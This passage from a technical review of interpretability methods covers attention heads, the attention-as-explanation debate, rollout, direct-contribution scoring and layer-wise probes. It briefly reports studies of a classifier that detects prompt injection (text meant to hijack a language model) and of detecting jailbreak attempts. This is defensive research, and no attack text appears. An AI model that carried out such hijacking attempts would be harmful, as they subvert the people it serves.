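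It is better to plot all the heads in a grid of layers by heads and report each layer's highest value alongside its average. Choosing the head with the highest value on one set of terms and reporting its share of attention on another set keeps chance from inflating the result.

### Comparing a model before and after specialist training

If a general model and its specialist version have the same architecture, researchers can compare them head by head. Nugent and colleagues did this with BERT, a 2018 model in which each token can attend to the text before and after it. They trained the 12-layer version further on 2.2 million Reuters articles about business and finance, which raised its F1 score for classifying news about environmental, social and governance (ESG) controversies from 0.78 to 0.82. To compare each head before and after this training, they flattened its attention matrices into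 lists of numbers and calculated their cosine similarity. Layers 2–5 had hardly changed, while layers 1 and 6–12 had changed a lot. The researchers concluded that the financial training had added linguistic information to layers 1 and 6–12, and that layers 2–5 handle lower-level patterns common to all fields.

Cosine similarity is poor at detecting changes in attention to domain terms, because the largest weights dominate it. If the term in the 12-token example lost two thirds of its attention to the other seven words, the cosine similarity between the old and new weights would still be 0.996. A shift in attention to BERT's special tokens could lower the similarity considerably without affecting any financial term. Nugent and colleagues also counted how often each head attended to named entities. In the original BERT, a few heads in layers 8–11 did this most. After the financial training,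 the main heads were in layers 1, 11 and 12, and after further training on the ESG task they were in layers 1, 7 and 9. The main layers moved so much that it's hard to call any of them the place where the model handles companies. The study also lacked a version trained further on non-financial text, which would have shown how much of the change came from finance.

*Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations* (Ho, 2024) is the closest study to the procedure in this section. It compares three models, each with 32 layers of 32 heads. Mistral 7B is a general-purpose model. SaulLM-7B-Base is Mistral 7B after further training on 30 billion tokens of mostly American, European and British legal text, and SaulLM-7B-Instruct was also trained to follow instructions, some of them legal. Ho used seven short texts from earlier research, of which six were from Indian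 statutes and one described a theft from a van. Each text had one legal concept marked, such as a condition, a prohibited action or a piece of evidence. For each of the 1,024 heads, Ho calculated the share of attention on the marked words, leaving out the start token and punctuation, and subtracted Mistral 7B's share from that of each legal model.

The changes were small. For four of the seven concepts, the average change in a layer rarely exceeded 0.01 in either direction. Some concepts gained a little attention in the earlier layers, especially after the instruction training, and often lost some in the later ones. Ho also described how the changes were distributed over the 1,024 heads:

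| Concept | Skewness, Base | Skewness, Instruct | Kurtosis, Base | Kurtosis, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | −0.33 | +0.39 | 6.32 | 5.44 |
| Term being defined | −1.69 | +0.27 | 14.05 | 10.02 |
| Piece of evidence | −1.65 | +0.60 | 9.74 | 7.24 |
| Permitted action | −0.84 | −0.16 | 7.37 | 4.08 |
| Prohibited action | +1.14 | +1.33 | 12.35 | 11.43 |
| Role | −0.88 | −0.08 | 6.85 | 6.80 |
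| Facts of the case | −0.77 | −0.23 | 5.55 | 5.06 |

Skewness shows only which side of the average has the longer tail, so the negative values in the Base column are weak evidence for Ho's interpretation that legal training diverted attention away from most of the concepts. If nine heads each gain 0.01 and one loses 0.05, the skewness is negative although attention has increased on average. The kurtosis is more informative. Its high values mean that most heads barely changed and a few changed a lot, and a per-layer average hides those few. Kurtosis fell for all seven concepts after the instruction training, which supports Ho's view that this stage spread the changes more evenly.

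Ho then looked at individual heads. In the phrase "notice of retrenchment" (retrenchment is the dismissal of surplus workers), the tokenizer splits the last word into "ret", "rench" and "ment". In head 31 of layer 3, legal training changed the attention to "notice" and "of" but not to the three pieces of "retrenchment". The words "was", "given" and "to" attended significantly to "notice" in Mistral 7B, but less in the legal model. After legal training, a head in layer 28 also attended more to "jud" in "Adjudicating Authority" but not to the other pieces. Ho concludes that the models' representations of legal knowledge do not match human legal concepts, which cover the whole phrase.

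That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which comes from two heads out of 1,024. A head does not need to attend to every piece of a phrase to use it, because earlier layers may already have combined the pieces at one position. "Notice" is also the grammatical head of its phrase, and grammatical role was the best predictor of attention in the study by Maiorca and colleagues. The change may therefore concern how the model connects nouns and verbs rather than the legal concept.

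Ho uses the share of attention to measure how far a model "utilizes" a legal concept. But the study has only one text per concept, so a difference between "role" and "condition" could instead be a difference between the two sentences. Suppose the change in a layer's share varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.02. One text would be too few to establish a change of 0.01, but averaging over 100 texts would reduce the standard error to 0.002. The study also doesn't use ordinary phrases from the same sentences as controls, or include a version of Mistral 7B trained further on non-legal text. Without these, even a reliable change might be a general effect of more training.

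Even with more texts, attention scores would not show whether the model uses the phrases it attends to. Legal training also changes the value and output matrices, so a head can give "notice" the same attention as before and copy something different from it. Ho did not change any weights or activations to see whether the answers depended on them. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) reports such a test on medical models that read images, in which swapping the values changed the answers more than swapping the attention weights. Ho describes the results as preliminary, and they are best read as showing only that two rounds of legal training hardly changed how much attention most of the marked phrases received. That isn't surprising, since Maiorca and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the attention rankings of general models and their instruction-trained versions.

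### Heads that find the relevant passage

Heads that attend strongly to domain terms may be looking for whatever is relevant to the question, in any field. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Heads*, studied such heads with 5,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that each require two documents to answer. They mixed the two relevant documents with eight irrelevant ones and moved the relevant pair through nine positions. For each head, they averaged the attention from every token of the question (or of the answer) to every token of a document:

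A(Q→D) = (1 / (|Q| · |D|)) · Σ A(q, d) over all q in Q and d in D

Dividing by the document's length |D| makes long and short documents comparable, but the resulting values are much smaller than attention shares. For a 100-token document, a value of 0.006 corresponds to a share of 0.6.

A head counted as activated if both relevant documents got more attention than any of the irrelevant ones. An "expert head" had to be activated for more than 60% of the questions and rank in the top 10% of activated heads for attention to the relevant documents, and it had to meet both criteria at all nine positions. Only 18 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B qualified, all in layers 8–17. Mistral 7B had 12, in layers 15–19, and Qwen2.5-7B had 14 out of 784, in layers 14–24. Testing every position is a strong control because it excludes heads that merely attend more to the beginning or end of a text.

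These heads are good at finding relevant documents. When the researchers ranked documents for new HotpotQA questions by combining votes from five of Llama's heads, 91% of the documents in the top two places were relevant, compared with 66% when they asked the model itself to rank them. On another set of questions, 2WikiMultiHopQA, the two methods performed almost equally (77.3% and 76.5%). The heads were also more active when the model answered correctly, but this does not show that they cause correct answers, since an easy question could lead to both. In the paper's "layer-wise ablation", the researchers ranked documents with all the heads of one layer at a time, without removing anything from the model.

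Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy Clinical Diagnosis Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, searched for heads in a similar way. In hospital records, they marked the physical examination, laboratory and radiology findings that matter for diagnosing appendicitis, pancreatitis and cholecystitis. They then counted how often each head's largest attention weight fell on a marked finding while the model wrote about the diagnostic procedure. They state that this score does not establish that a head is causally responsible for correct diagnoses. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ten highest-scoring heads were largely the same for all three diseases.

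From these they selected four heads in Qwen2.5-7B: head 15 in layer 19, heads 5 and 25 in layer 21, and head 7 in layer 22. Wu and colleagues tested the same model with general-knowledge questions and found 14 expert heads, which include three of these four. The expected overlap for four heads picked at random from the model's 784 would be 0.07. (This assumes that both studies number layers and heads in the same way, but such a close match would be unlikely otherwise.) The heads that attend to clinical findings in hospital records are therefore probably general heads for finding relevant passages. A researcher can check this for any "medical" head by measuring its attention to the relevant clause of a contract or the key sentence of a news story.

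## Whether attention weights show what a model uses

Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights can explain a model's output. Their early experiments used much simpler models than today's decoders, so only some of the results carry over.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested text classifiers, question-answering models and models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of these models used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors, and an output layer turned the average into a prediction. Two of the tasks, detecting diabetes and telling chronic from acute anaemia, used hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words each.

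They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the words with the highest weights should also rank high on other measures of importance. They compared attention with the gradient (how fast the prediction changes as a word's input changes) and with the effect of leaving the word out. The rank correlation between attention and gradient was only moderate. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was about 0.37 for film reviews, 0.38 to 0.47 for diabetes and 0.42 to 0.43 for anaemia. It rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the same tasks when they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately.

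Jain and Wallace also expected different attention weights to give a different prediction. To test this, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but changed its prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but weights that favoured "was" gave the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was the records of patients whom the model classed as diabetic, where shifting the attention did change the prediction. They suspect that a few words in these records are near-certain signs of diabetes, so attention may be more trustworthy when a text contains a decisive specialist term.

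*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested attention weights by erasing them. The models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes, and some attended to whole sentences. For these, the test set one sentence's weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and ran the output layer again. On questions from Yahoo Answers, erasing the highest weight changed the decision and erasing a random one did not in 8.7% of cases. The reverse happened in 1.3%. High weights therefore carry some information about importance. But in about 90% of cases neither erasure changed the decision, although these models usually had ten sentences or fewer to attend to.

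They then erased items one after another, in order of importance, until the decision changed. Ranking the items by gradient often required fewer erasures than ranking them by attention weight. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, texts where the gradient ranking required fewer erasures outnumbered those where it required more by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without this mixing, attention weights did about as well as the gradient or better.

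Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept that attention correlates weakly with other measures but object to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace changed a trained model's attention weights separately for each text, although the model had learned its attention together with its other parameters. Their search does not show that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

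They first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. With equal attention weights for all words, the F1 score for sorting news articles hardly fell (0.964 to 0.960), so that task cannot be used to test whether attention weights show what a model uses. The score for diabetes fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then passed the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation, and did the same with weights from a model they had trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores.

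| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| The original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| The model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights are not arbitrary, because they helped a model that did not produce them. The alternative weights were much less useful for diabetes and film reviews, but they were just as useful for anaemia, so this defence of attention fails there.

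### What carries over to today's decoders

None of these studies tested a transformer. Jain and Wallace got similar results with the dot-product attention that transformers use, but they tested it only as a single layer on top of another encoder. Serrano and Smith warn that models with many heads or several layers of attention could behave differently.

Alternative weights are probably easy to find largely because the output is yes-or-no. Such a classifier bases its prediction on a single number, the weighted sum of one score per word. An average film review in these experiments had 179 words, so the 179 weights only had to add up to 1 and give the same weighted sum. In a decoder, a head outputs a vector, often with 128 independent components. If a text has 40 tokens with linearly independent value vectors, only one set of weights gives exactly that output, though a different output may not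 affect later layers. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train models with alternative attention for question answering and inference between sentences, but the method failed to produce different weights on those tasks.

The effect of mixing applies more directly. Both critical studies found that attention matched importance better when each vector represented only its own word. In a decoder, vectors are like this only at the input to the first layer. By layer 20, every position after the first has been through 19 rounds of mixing with earlier positions. A high weight on "elia" therefore shows attention to that position, but the information there may come from earlier ones.

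Serrano and Smith's test also needs adapting. With tens of thousands of possible next tokens, almost any disturbance might change the top choice. Measuring how far the score of "spinal" falls relative to "heart" is therefore better than counting changed answers.

### Two dissociations from 2026

More recent work has compared attention weights with the effects of interventions inside transformers. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a two-layer encoder to sort elliptic curves (a type of cubic equation) into two classes, using 128 numbers computed from each curve. The encoder was about 99% accurate. Konda then used activation patching to measure how much the number at each position affected the classification, and compared this with the attention each position received from the token that collects information for the output.

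Position 31 had the largest patching effect, 0.034, but received less than 0.01 of the attention. Position 11 received the most attention of the positions listed, 0.101, but had an effect below 0.01. But position 13 was high on both measures, with an effect of 0.031 and attention of 0.095.

However, the attention figures come from only one of the first layer's four heads, and another head may have copied the number at position 31. The effects are also small, as no single position closed more than 3.4% of the gap between the two classes. Attention was informative at a coarser level. The numbers at prime positions determine all the others, and across 50 trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to those positions than to the rest.

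Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studied a model that also has attention over its own earlier layers. In this design, which its developers call Block Attention Residuals, each attention or MLP block receives a softmax-weighted average of earlier stages instead of their plain sum. Javadov set the weight of one stage at a time to zero, rescaled the rest, and measured how much the log probability of the correct answer fell on 200 lookup questions.

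| Source | Weight in attention blocks | Cost of removal | Weight in MLP blocks | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Current group of layers | 0.34 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| Most recent completed group | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Older completed groups | 0.37 | 1.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |

In both types of block, removing the source with the largest weight did not have the largest effect. In the MLP blocks, the embeddings had less than half the weight of the current group, but removing them had about five times the effect.

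Averaging may explain part of this mismatch. Nearly all of the embeddings' effect comes from the first third of the layers, but the table averages the weights over all 28 layers, and only for the final token. If the early MLP blocks gave the embeddings much more weight than the later blocks did, a layer-by-layer comparison would show a smaller mismatch. The evidence also comes from one trained model, which answered only 54% of the four-choice questions correctly. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat an average attention weight as a measure of importance.

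### A large weight on a short vector

A weight can be misleading in three ways. The simplest is that the head multiplies it by a vector that may be long or short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xWᵥ + bᵥ)Wₒ

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the vector the head would copy from position j at full weight. They propose measuring the length of each term in the sum, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, which is the value-weighted attention that Maiorca and colleagues used. Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to a comma and 0.3 to "elia", and the transformed vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 4. The comma then contributes a vector of length 0.35 and "elia" one of length 1.2, so "elia" contributes more than three times as much with less than half the weight.

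In BERT, this measure lowered the apparent contribution of separators and punctuation, which had received much of the attention in earlier analyses, because their vectors were short. The more attention a head gave the separator token, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words there was almost no such relationship (−0.06).

Value-weighted attention also introduces a confound for specialist vocabulary. Kobayashi and colleagues found that rarer words have longer transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. A rare term like "hydromyelia" could therefore score high in many layers whether or not those layers do any processing specific to medicine. The result comes from BERT and may be weaker in a decoder, but it makes control words of equal frequency even more important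 for value-weighted attention than for plain weights.

Because the measure ignores direction, two heads whose long vectors cancel each other out would both get high scores.

### Information that has already moved

An attention weight can also mislead because the attended position already holds information from other tokens. A head that attends to "disorder" may be using information that an earlier layer copied there from "hydromyelia". *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, for tracing attention back to the input.

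Rollout averages the heads of each layer into a single matrix Ā and adds the identity matrix I to represent the residual stream. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the usual version:

Â = 0.5Ā + 0.5I

The product of these matrices, with the latest layer on the left, estimates how much each input token contributes to each position.

As an example, take a two-layer model and the three tokens "hydromyelia" (treated as one token), "disorder" and "the". In layer 1, "disorder" gives the term 0.8 of its attention and itself 0.2, while "the" gives 0.1 to the term, 0.1 to "disorder" and 0.8 to itself. In layer 2, "the" gives 0.1 to the term, 0.7 to "disorder" and 0.2 to itself. Going by layer 2 alone, "disorder" seems seven times as important as the term. After adding the identity matrix, the term's rollout at "the" is

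0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.22

and that of "disorder" is 0.24. Most of the difference disappears because much of what "the" takes from "disorder" came from the term.

Attention flow treats the same connections as pipes with limited capacity and calculates the most that could pass from "the" down to each input token. The route through "disorder" can carry 0.35 to the term and the other two routes can carry 0.05 each, for a total of 0.45. The total for "disorder" is 0.40, so flow and rollout rank the tokens differently. Flow also takes far more computation. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

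Neither method corrects for the length or direction of the vectors. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) explains that rollout assumes the layers combine token identities linearly, in proportion to the attention weights. Rollout also leaves out the MLP blocks, and its equal split between attention and the residual stream is a convention. The result is the same whether the researcher asks about "spinal" or "heart", because the calculation does not use the answer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not of how the hidden states change.

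In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, so any share that rollout assigns to it in one layer stays with it in all earlier layers. If every later position gave the first token 0.6 of its attention in each of 32 layers, all the other tokens together would keep 0.7³² of the rollout, or about 0.00001. Leaving out the first token and rescaling each layer's weights avoids this, but also ignores anything the first token contributes.

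*AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative decoder and compared it with its own method, which changes the attention to a token and records the effect on the output. On reading-comprehension questions, rollout identified the relevant text with a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the new method. The comparison favours a method that tests the output directly, and it excluded attention flow, which required too much computation for large models.

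### Tracing vectors instead of weights

Ferrando and Voita trace vectors back through the network instead. Their method, Information Flow Routes, starts from the final hidden state and asks how much each incoming vector contributed to it. If y is the sum of the vectors z₁ to zₘ, the calculation is

proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's components. Each vector's importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all the vectors. The method keeps the connections above a chosen threshold and repeats the calculation one step further down, until it reaches the input. Because it works with the vectors a head writes, it takes both their length and their direction into account.

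Suppose three components write (3, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0), which add up to (4, 0). Their proximities are 2, 1 and 0, so their importances are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The last component has an importance of 0 even though it changed the sum from (5, 0) to (4, 0). A head that suppresses a wrong answer can get an importance of 0 in the same way.

On two tasks in GPT-2 Small, the routes included the heads that researchers had previously found by patching. The method took 5 seconds on 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching procedure. But the routes also contained generic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token. These heads disappeared from the routes only when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the scores for a contrasting set of sentences.

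This method also identified the separate heads for code, addition and non-English text in Llama 2-7B. Most of the important heads for addition and subtraction were the same, but several mattered for only one. The method revealed no separate heads for individual languages, only for non-English text in general. The routes were compared with patching only in GPT-2 Small, so it remains uncertain how much worse Llama 2-7B would do on code if its code heads were removed. A vector can also be close to the sum at one layer without affecting the answer, for instance if later layers cancel it.

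### Contribution to the answer

The remaining gap concerns direction. A head can write a long vector that has no bearing on the answer, and its direct contribution shows whether this is the case. For token j and one head, the direct contribution is

φⱼ = u · αⱼf(xⱼ)

where u is the row of the output matrix for the answer or, to compare two answers, the row for "spinal" minus the row for "heart". If u has a length of 1 and the vector of length 1.2 from "elia" is at right angles to it, "elia" contributes nothing. If the comma's vector, of length 0.35, is at an angle of 60° to u, the comma contributes 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.18. The comma is ahead again, as it was by plain weight, but for a different reason.

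This measure can miss much of what attention heads do because it leaves out indirect effects. In Konda's elliptic-curve model, the heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the output, and most of the rest came from an MLP block in the last layer. But the token that feeds the output starts out the same for every curve, so any information it holds about a particular curve must have come through attention. Low direct contributions therefore do not show that heads are dispensable.

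The measure can still reveal specialisation that an average hides. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* gave GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", and measured whether each head favoured the true answer or the copied falsehood. In GPT-2, the size of a head's contribution varied much more with the category of the answer, such as a place or a language, than with the category of the subject. The differences were larger in Pythia-6.9B, where head 5 in layer 24 favoured the falsehood when the answer was a location and the truth when it was a language. Its average over the data set was only 0.03, so a search based on that average would have missed it.

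In this study, the heads that favour the true answer seem to suppress copying in general, whether the copied word is right or wrong. When the researchers put the true answer in the first sentence instead of the falsehood, increasing these heads' attention tenfold made GPT-2 give the true answer less than 70% of the time. Such heads are therefore easy to misread as supplying the fact. The topics were limited mostly to places, languages, organisations and people, and the researchers did not intervene on heads separately for each topic.

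### Combining direction with size

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) combined direct contribution with the proximity measure in a study of a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injection (text meant to hijack a language model). Their influence score for head h in layer k is

S = Δ · C · α

Δ is the head's direct contribution to "injection" over "benign", and C is its share of the layer's attention output, measured by proximity. Here α is the layer's share of the contributions from all attention layers, not an attention weight. A head scores high only if all three are large. But Δ already grows with the length of the head's vector, so multiplying by C partly counts that length twice.

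To test the score, they removed the six highest-scoring heads and compared the result with removing six heads chosen by Δ or C alone. Among heads that dominated in correctly detected attacks, removing those chosen by the combined score reduced detections by 257 out of roughly 10,000 attacks, compared with 161 for Δ and 117 for C. Among heads that dominated in correctly recognised benign prompts, removing those chosen by Δ alone lowered the F1 score by 0.015, compared with 0.009 for the combined score. Even then, the classifier recognised 47 more benign prompts than before, so removing these heads did not damage the ability they supposedly supported. The results give little reason to prefer the combined score to Δ.

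### Scoring heads by what they write from a passage

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) provides the best evidence for looking at what heads write. It presents LOCOS, a method for finding heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the question and the relevant passage share no wording. For example, a head may have to attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", the name of the person connected with it in the text. In the paper's illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" 0.30 of its attention but writes nothing towards "Yuki", while another gives it only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to the score of "Yuki".

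LOCOS adds up a head's direct contributions φ from the n tokens of the relevant passage and subtracts its contributions from the rest of the text, scaled to the same length:

score = Σ φⱼ (inside the passage) − n/(N − n) · Σ φⱼ (outside the passage)

N is the total number of tokens, and the final score is the average over all tokens of correct answers. Suppose the passage has 10 tokens and the rest of the text has 1,000. A head that contributes 1.3 from the passage and 2.0 from the rest scores 1.3 − 0.02 = 1.28. A head that contributes 0.002 from every token contributes slightly more than 2 in total but scores 0, because the passage tokens contribute no more than the others.

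To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues removed the top 50 heads by replacing each head's query with an average one, then measured how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones (ROUGE-L, where 1 is a perfect match). The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The earlier attention method in the table gives higher scores to heads whose largest weight falls on the token the model then writes.

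| Heads removed from Qwen3-8B | Match with the correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Random heads | 0.36 to 0.40 |
| Earlier attention method, heads chosen on the same kind of task | 0.337 |
| Earlier attention method, heads chosen on literal copying | 0.292 |
| Attention weights inside the passage minus outside | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

In this model, about half of the improvement over the best earlier method came from comparing the passage with the rest of the text, which also works with plain attention weights. The other half came from using direct contributions instead of weights. LOCOS had a larger advantage over the same comparison with weights in Qwen3-32B (0.077 against 0.346). The two performed about equally in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Weights did better in Gemma-3-27B, where removing 20 heads reduced the match to 0.118 with weights and 0.369 with LOCOS. Attention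 weights with a good baseline are therefore more useful than the 2019 debate might suggest, although LOCOS was more reliable across the six models.

Gema and colleagues tested whether removing heads that contribute to the right answer is enough to lower that answer's score. They removed the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which also contribute strongly to the answer but mainly from outside the passage. The models performed about as well as they did with random heads removed.

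The heads appear to be specific to retrieval from the text, since removing them left the models' arithmetic and their recall of facts, such as which country Paris belongs to, near normal. The existing results therefore apply more directly to a model that answers questions about a patient's record than to one that completes "hydromyelia, a disorder of the", which has to recall the fact from training. A researcher could treat the term "hydromyelia" as the passage and score heads by what they write from it, but LOCOS has not been validated for that purpose.

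LOCOS measures direct contribution, so it misses indirect effects. This could bias it towards late layers, which contained most of its top heads in the Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-27B. Activation patching on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B also placed its top ten heads in the upper layers, but only two of those heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were in the LOCOS top ten. Gema and colleagues therefore interpret the highest-scoring heads as important collectively, and their tests do not show that any particular head is necessary.

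## Testing each layer's hidden states for domain information

Attention weights and direct contributions describe what a head reads and writes, while a probe tests what information the hidden state contains at a given layer, whichever component put it there. The researcher trains a small classifier on each layer's hidden states to predict a label, such as whether a term is medical, and plots accuracy by layer.

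### Training one probe per layer

The first step is to run every sentence through the model and save the hidden state at one position in every layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt, which gives 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers per question (one for the embedding and one for each of 28 layers). At each layer, its pipeline rescales every dimension to the same mean and spread, reduces the vectors to the 16 directions along which they vary most, and trains a logistic regression. It repeats this five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the questions for testing. It computes the rescaling and the 16 directions from the training questions only, to keep information about the test questions out of the probe.

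For a hidden state h, the logistic regression gives the probability of "medical" as

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where training sets the direction w and the offset b. A regularised probe also pays a penalty that grows with the length of w. Some such restriction is necessary because a hidden state usually has more dimensions than the researcher has sentences. With 400 sentences and 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training sentences perfectly, even if their labels are random.

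Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, provide a good model for the testing stage. Their probes predict whether an answer to a medical exam question is correct, but the same design would apply to probes that predict whether a text is medical. They trained on 400 questions in textbook style and tested on 100 others, keeping the correct and incorrect versions of each question in the same set. The AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance) averaged 0.775 across four models. It fell by 0.03 on medical specialties missing from the training set and by 0.10 on questions rewritten as clinical notes, patients' questions or internet slang. It fell by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other exam collections. A domain probe may transfer better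 or worse than these probes did, and testing it only on new terms from the same dataset would not show which.

Mishra and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling the test questions 1,000 times, keeping the two versions of each question together. The 95% interval for Llama-3-8B was 0.74 to 0.86. Typically, eight layers had intervals that overlapped with the best layer's, even though the researchers probed only every second layer. A peak in the layer-by-layer scores is therefore weak evidence that one layer is better than its neighbours. A study of domain terms should resample whole terms with all their sentences, because sentences about the same term, such as "hydromyelia", are not independent tests.

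### What the accuracy has to beat

Chance is the easiest baseline to beat. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compares a probe for ten emotions with several harder ones:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the token embeddings | 54.5% |
| Classifier using only TF-IDF word counts | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

Layer 11 is 54 points above chance but only 9 points above what a classifier can get from the words alone.

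A bag-of-words baseline, such as a TF-IDF classifier, is especially important when testing for domain information because each field has its own vocabulary. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that TF-IDF reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and jailbreak attempts, which often contain telltale words. On sentiment, where single words can mislead (as in "not bad"), it reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that used hidden states. Distinguishing medical from legal text is probably closer to detecting toxic text or jailbreak attempts than to classifying sentiment.

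A stricter test uses texts whose vocabulary points to the wrong answer. On 220 queries with misleading cues about the capabilities they required, *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports 79% accuracy for probes on Llama 3.1 8B and about 62% for classifiers given only the text. A domain study could use a contract dispute between a hospital and its supplier of heart valves, a legal matter full of medical words.

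If every sentence uses the same template and the test terms don't appear in the training data, a bag-of-words baseline has no useful features. Counting word pieces or short letter sequences gives a fairer baseline, because related terms such as "hydromyelia" and "syringomyelia" can share an ending.

The baseline accuracy of a probe on the embeddings depends on the token position. At the last token of a shared template, it is at chance because that token is the same in every prompt. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) found this pattern in Llama-3-8B, where the accuracy of probes for four concepts was close to 50% at the final token's embedding and well above 50% in every later layer. But probes could also detect the concepts from the average of all the token embeddings, so the later layers may only have copied information about some words to the final position.

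Another baseline is an untrained model with the same architecture and random weights. Its vectors still differ from token to token, so a probe can learn which ones belong to medical words. *Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis* (Zhao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) cites earlier work in which classifiers trained on enough data often did as well with random embeddings as with embeddings from a trained model.

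### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising which words have which label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task, which gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

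They tested the method on parts of speech in ELMo, an older LSTM language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe was hardly more accurate, but it was much better at memorising. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered the real accuracy by only 0.1 points. These results are a good reason to start with a linear probe.

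Suppose a linear probe for medical terms scores 94% on the token embeddings and 96% at layer 12, where it scores 70% on a control task. Its selectivity at layer 12 is 26 points, so memorising words is unlikely to explain the whole result. But its accuracy on medical terms is only 2 points higher than at the embeddings, a difference of four sentences in a test set of 200. Layer 12 contains information about whether a term is medical, but nearly all of it was already available in the embeddings.

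This example only works if the test sentences contain terms from the training set. If the researcher splits the data by term, which is best for the main test, the random labels of the test terms are unpredictable and the control accuracy is 50% at every layer. This split already rules out memorisation of whole terms, but not of word pieces that the terms share.

Selectivity can also be misleading in comparisons between layers. In ELMo, the first layer had a slightly higher real accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but a lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The second layer was more selective only because its control accuracy was lower, which means that word identity was harder to decode there. The same could happen in a transformer, since *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that token identity is easiest to decode in the earliest layers.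 Selectivity may therefore rise with depth because word identity is lost, even if there is no gain in domain information.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. Its probing method scored 74% on a control task for parts of speech, which suggested poor selectivity, but another of its experiments suggested the opposite. If the hidden state encodes the word's identity, control accuracy depends on the hidden state as well as the probe. Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as a sign that the result is inconclusive, which seems right.

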